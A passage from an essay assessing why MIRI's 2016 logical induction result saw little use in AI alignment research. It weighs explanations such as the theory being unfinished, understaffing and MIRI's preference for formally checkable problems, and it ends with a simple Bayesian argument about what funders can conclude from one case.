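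The next steps proved difficult. Garrabrant found that an agent using a logical inductor could settle on taking five dollars when it could have ten, and that an inductor's early prices were too unreliable to serve as the starting beliefs of an updateless agent. Both problems arise where the theory of beliefs has to be combined with the theory of decisions. In 2022, two years after Soares's target date, Kosoy said Yudkowsky believed that the field was still far from a good theory of rational agents.

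This supports the view that the theory stalled, but not the view that logical induction was a necessary part of it. Kosoy was more hopeful and thought infra-Bayesianism, which does not use the logical induction criterion, gave her a concrete route to such a theory. BRIA theory does not use the criterion either. Researchers could therefore complete a theory of rational agents and still have no use for the 2016 result.

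A project that fails unless every part succeeds is also risky. If all four topics on MIRI's list are essential and each independently has an even chance of success, the chance of completing the theory is one in 16. A full solution to logical uncertainty would raise it to one in eight, but Garrabrant and colleagues claimed only a partial solution.

If the gap exists because the theory is unfinished, funders should judge the whole programme and not one theorem. But the programme's defenders could then answer any disappointment by pointing to a part that is still missing. Researchers could guard against this by saying in advance which later theorem will need their current result and when they expect to prove that theorem. Because Soares set his goal for 2020, people could see that progress had been slower than he hoped.

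### Too few people

In autumn 2016, MIRI employed seven technical researchers and had an annual budget of about $1.75 million. It hoped to grow to between 13 and 17. Very few people outside MIRI worked on the same questions, so the theory may have stalled for lack of researchers.

Andrew Critch, one of five people who wrote the 2016 paper, gave some support to this in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Using scores he called entirely subjective, he rated the neglect of agent foundations at 9 out of 10 in 2015 and 8 in 2020, and expected 7 in 2030. He rated the field's educational value at 8, but its helpfulness to existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, at only 3. That is low for someone who helped to create the field's best-known result, although he gave research on making AI systems robust in unfamiliar conditions only 1 for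 helpfulness.

MIRI itself moved away from the work. In 2016 it began a second research agenda, on machine learning, but later gave it lower priority, and the people working on it left. It also pursued research that it did not publish. Later, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* cites a book and its publicity as evidence that the institute can change direction, and describes plans unlike anything the institute had tried before.

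Low staffing may be both a cause and a result of the gap. Researchers who do not expect a theory to help will work on something else, and by one account Yudkowsky and Soares had come to feel that their own past alignment research had failed. A lack of money does not seem to have been the only obstacle, since MIRI was short of funds in 2016 but Open Philanthropy gave it much more the following year.

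In a later online exchange, people close to the subject disagreed widely about this. One participant thought humanity had not made even a half-serious attempt at the problem. He considered Garrabrant brilliant and credited him with a large share of the area's most valuable work over the past decade. But he thought fields that progress quickly usually have more than 100 excellent researchers, and often one or two people of historic ability as well. He imagined a dozen people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities.

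The other participant doubted that even this would be enough and thought the problem might need many hundreds of exceptional people. He called logical induction a genius technical insight but considered it not very valuable for alignment, about as valuable as "random philosophy", and expected most people to disagree. The first participant replied that Garrabrant had made progress on problems that people had originally called critical to alignment, and that anyone who now complained that the work had not aligned an AI system was changing the standard.

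The first participant also saw the weakness in his own argument. If the whole world had joined Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead in trying to put mathematics on a complete logical foundation, people might have reached Kurt Gödel's proof that this was impossible a little sooner, but they would probably have wasted more time. More researchers help only if the problem has a solution and they are looking in roughly the right place.

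If the gap exists because too few people worked on the problem, the lesson is to fund more researchers for longer and to make the work easier for academics to join. This conflicts with Dewey's advice. He thought most of the value of his funding came from drawing new researchers into AI safety, and that highly reliable agent design was bad at this because so few AI researchers found it interesting.

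### Problems where mistakes show

MIRI also had a reason for its choice of topics that did not depend on any particular theorem being useful. In a 2022 discussion of MIRI's strategy, Kosoy complained that the institute had favoured logic and causal networks and mostly ignored learning theory. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had looked under street lights because the light was better there, like the man in the old joke who searches for his keys under a lamp instead of where he dropped them. He thought that in vaguer areas people tend to try ideas until a bad one happens to meet their loose standards. MIRI wanted to train researchers on problems with sharp formal criteria, where even an inexperienced person can accept that an answer is wrong.

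In the 2016 reviews, for example, an outside reviewer of a MIRI paper on learning from long-delayed outcomes found gaps in the proof of its main theorem. The reviewer asked, for instance, why certain random quantities formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Soares admitted that the proof was lax, and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The reviewer did not have to share MIRI's views about AI to find these gaps. Likewise, Garrabrant's example of the five and the ten dollars showed conclusively that the obvious way to build an agent around a logical inductor can fail.

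The disagreement over whether the work mattered, by contrast, persisted after a long review and many conversations. Soares still attributed much of it to mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to pass on, and no reviewer could point to a faulty step in an intuition. A research group that chooses problems by how clearly it can recognise mistakes will therefore become good at proofs but no better at judging which theorems matter. It may even get worse at this if it drops important questions because they are hard to state exactly.

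Kosoy made a version of this objection. She asked whether MIRI had meant its research as a training exercise, in which case it should have moved on once that purpose was served, or whether, out of despair, it had worked where progress was easiest rather than where the solutions were likely to be. She thought the approach had helped define several real problems, including how an agent should act when others can predict it, but that the solutions lay elsewhere. She also defended some exploration without a clear direction. Game theory, information theory and the theory of computation all began with vague concepts and little data, and people developed them both by trying many things out of curiosity and by working on set problems.

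Those theories are encouraging examples, but they are famous because they succeeded. A fair comparison would also include failed attempts to formalise a vague concept, and nobody keeps a list of those.

Experiments can have sharp criteria too. Before testing any models, Dragonevskiy set a threshold for abandoning the project, and readers can check that the first test failed it. In another discussion of MIRI's views, a defender of the institute said it was nevertheless sceptical of most experiments because it expected to be able to predict many of the results and doubted that the rest would hold for much more capable systems. The objection about relevance therefore applies to experiments as well as theorems, since we may learn as little about future systems from a clear result on an existing model as from a proof about an ideal one.

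Being able to recognise mistakes is still useful, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on them. But it should influence how researchers work on a problem more than which problem they choose. A group could first ask what would have to be true for a result to matter, look for evidence about whether it is true, and then state the problem as precisely as possible. With logical induction, the precise statement came first, and few people then looked for evidence that it mattered.

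### What would tell the explanations apart

Someone could test how much deadlines matter by building an inductor that runs on ordinary computers and has useful finite-time bounds for some family of questions. If engineers adopted it, the weak guarantees were probably the obstacle, but if they ignored it, they probably had no need for it. Dewey's doubt would be much weaker if researchers traced a failure in a trained model to how it handles unproved claims, found that older methods could not fix it, and fixed it with a method derived from logical induction.

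If a successful theory of agents used the logical induction criterion in its main proofs, that would support the view that logical induction is one part of a larger theory. A successful theory that didn't use the criterion would show that logical induction was an unnecessary step. The staffing explanation is the hardest to test, because nobody can repeat the years after 2016 with ten times as many researchers. One could compare progress on formal approaches to alignment that had different numbers of researchers, but the more promising approaches would probably attract more of them.

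One case cannot settle whether formal research in general is worth funding. Suppose a funder thinks two views equally likely. On the hopeful view, one in five good theorems leads to an important use within a decade, and on the gloomy view, one in 50 does. The probability that a given theorem leads to no such use is 80% on the hopeful view and 98% on the gloomy one. After seeing one such theorem, the funder should lower the probability of the hopeful view only from 50% to about 45%.
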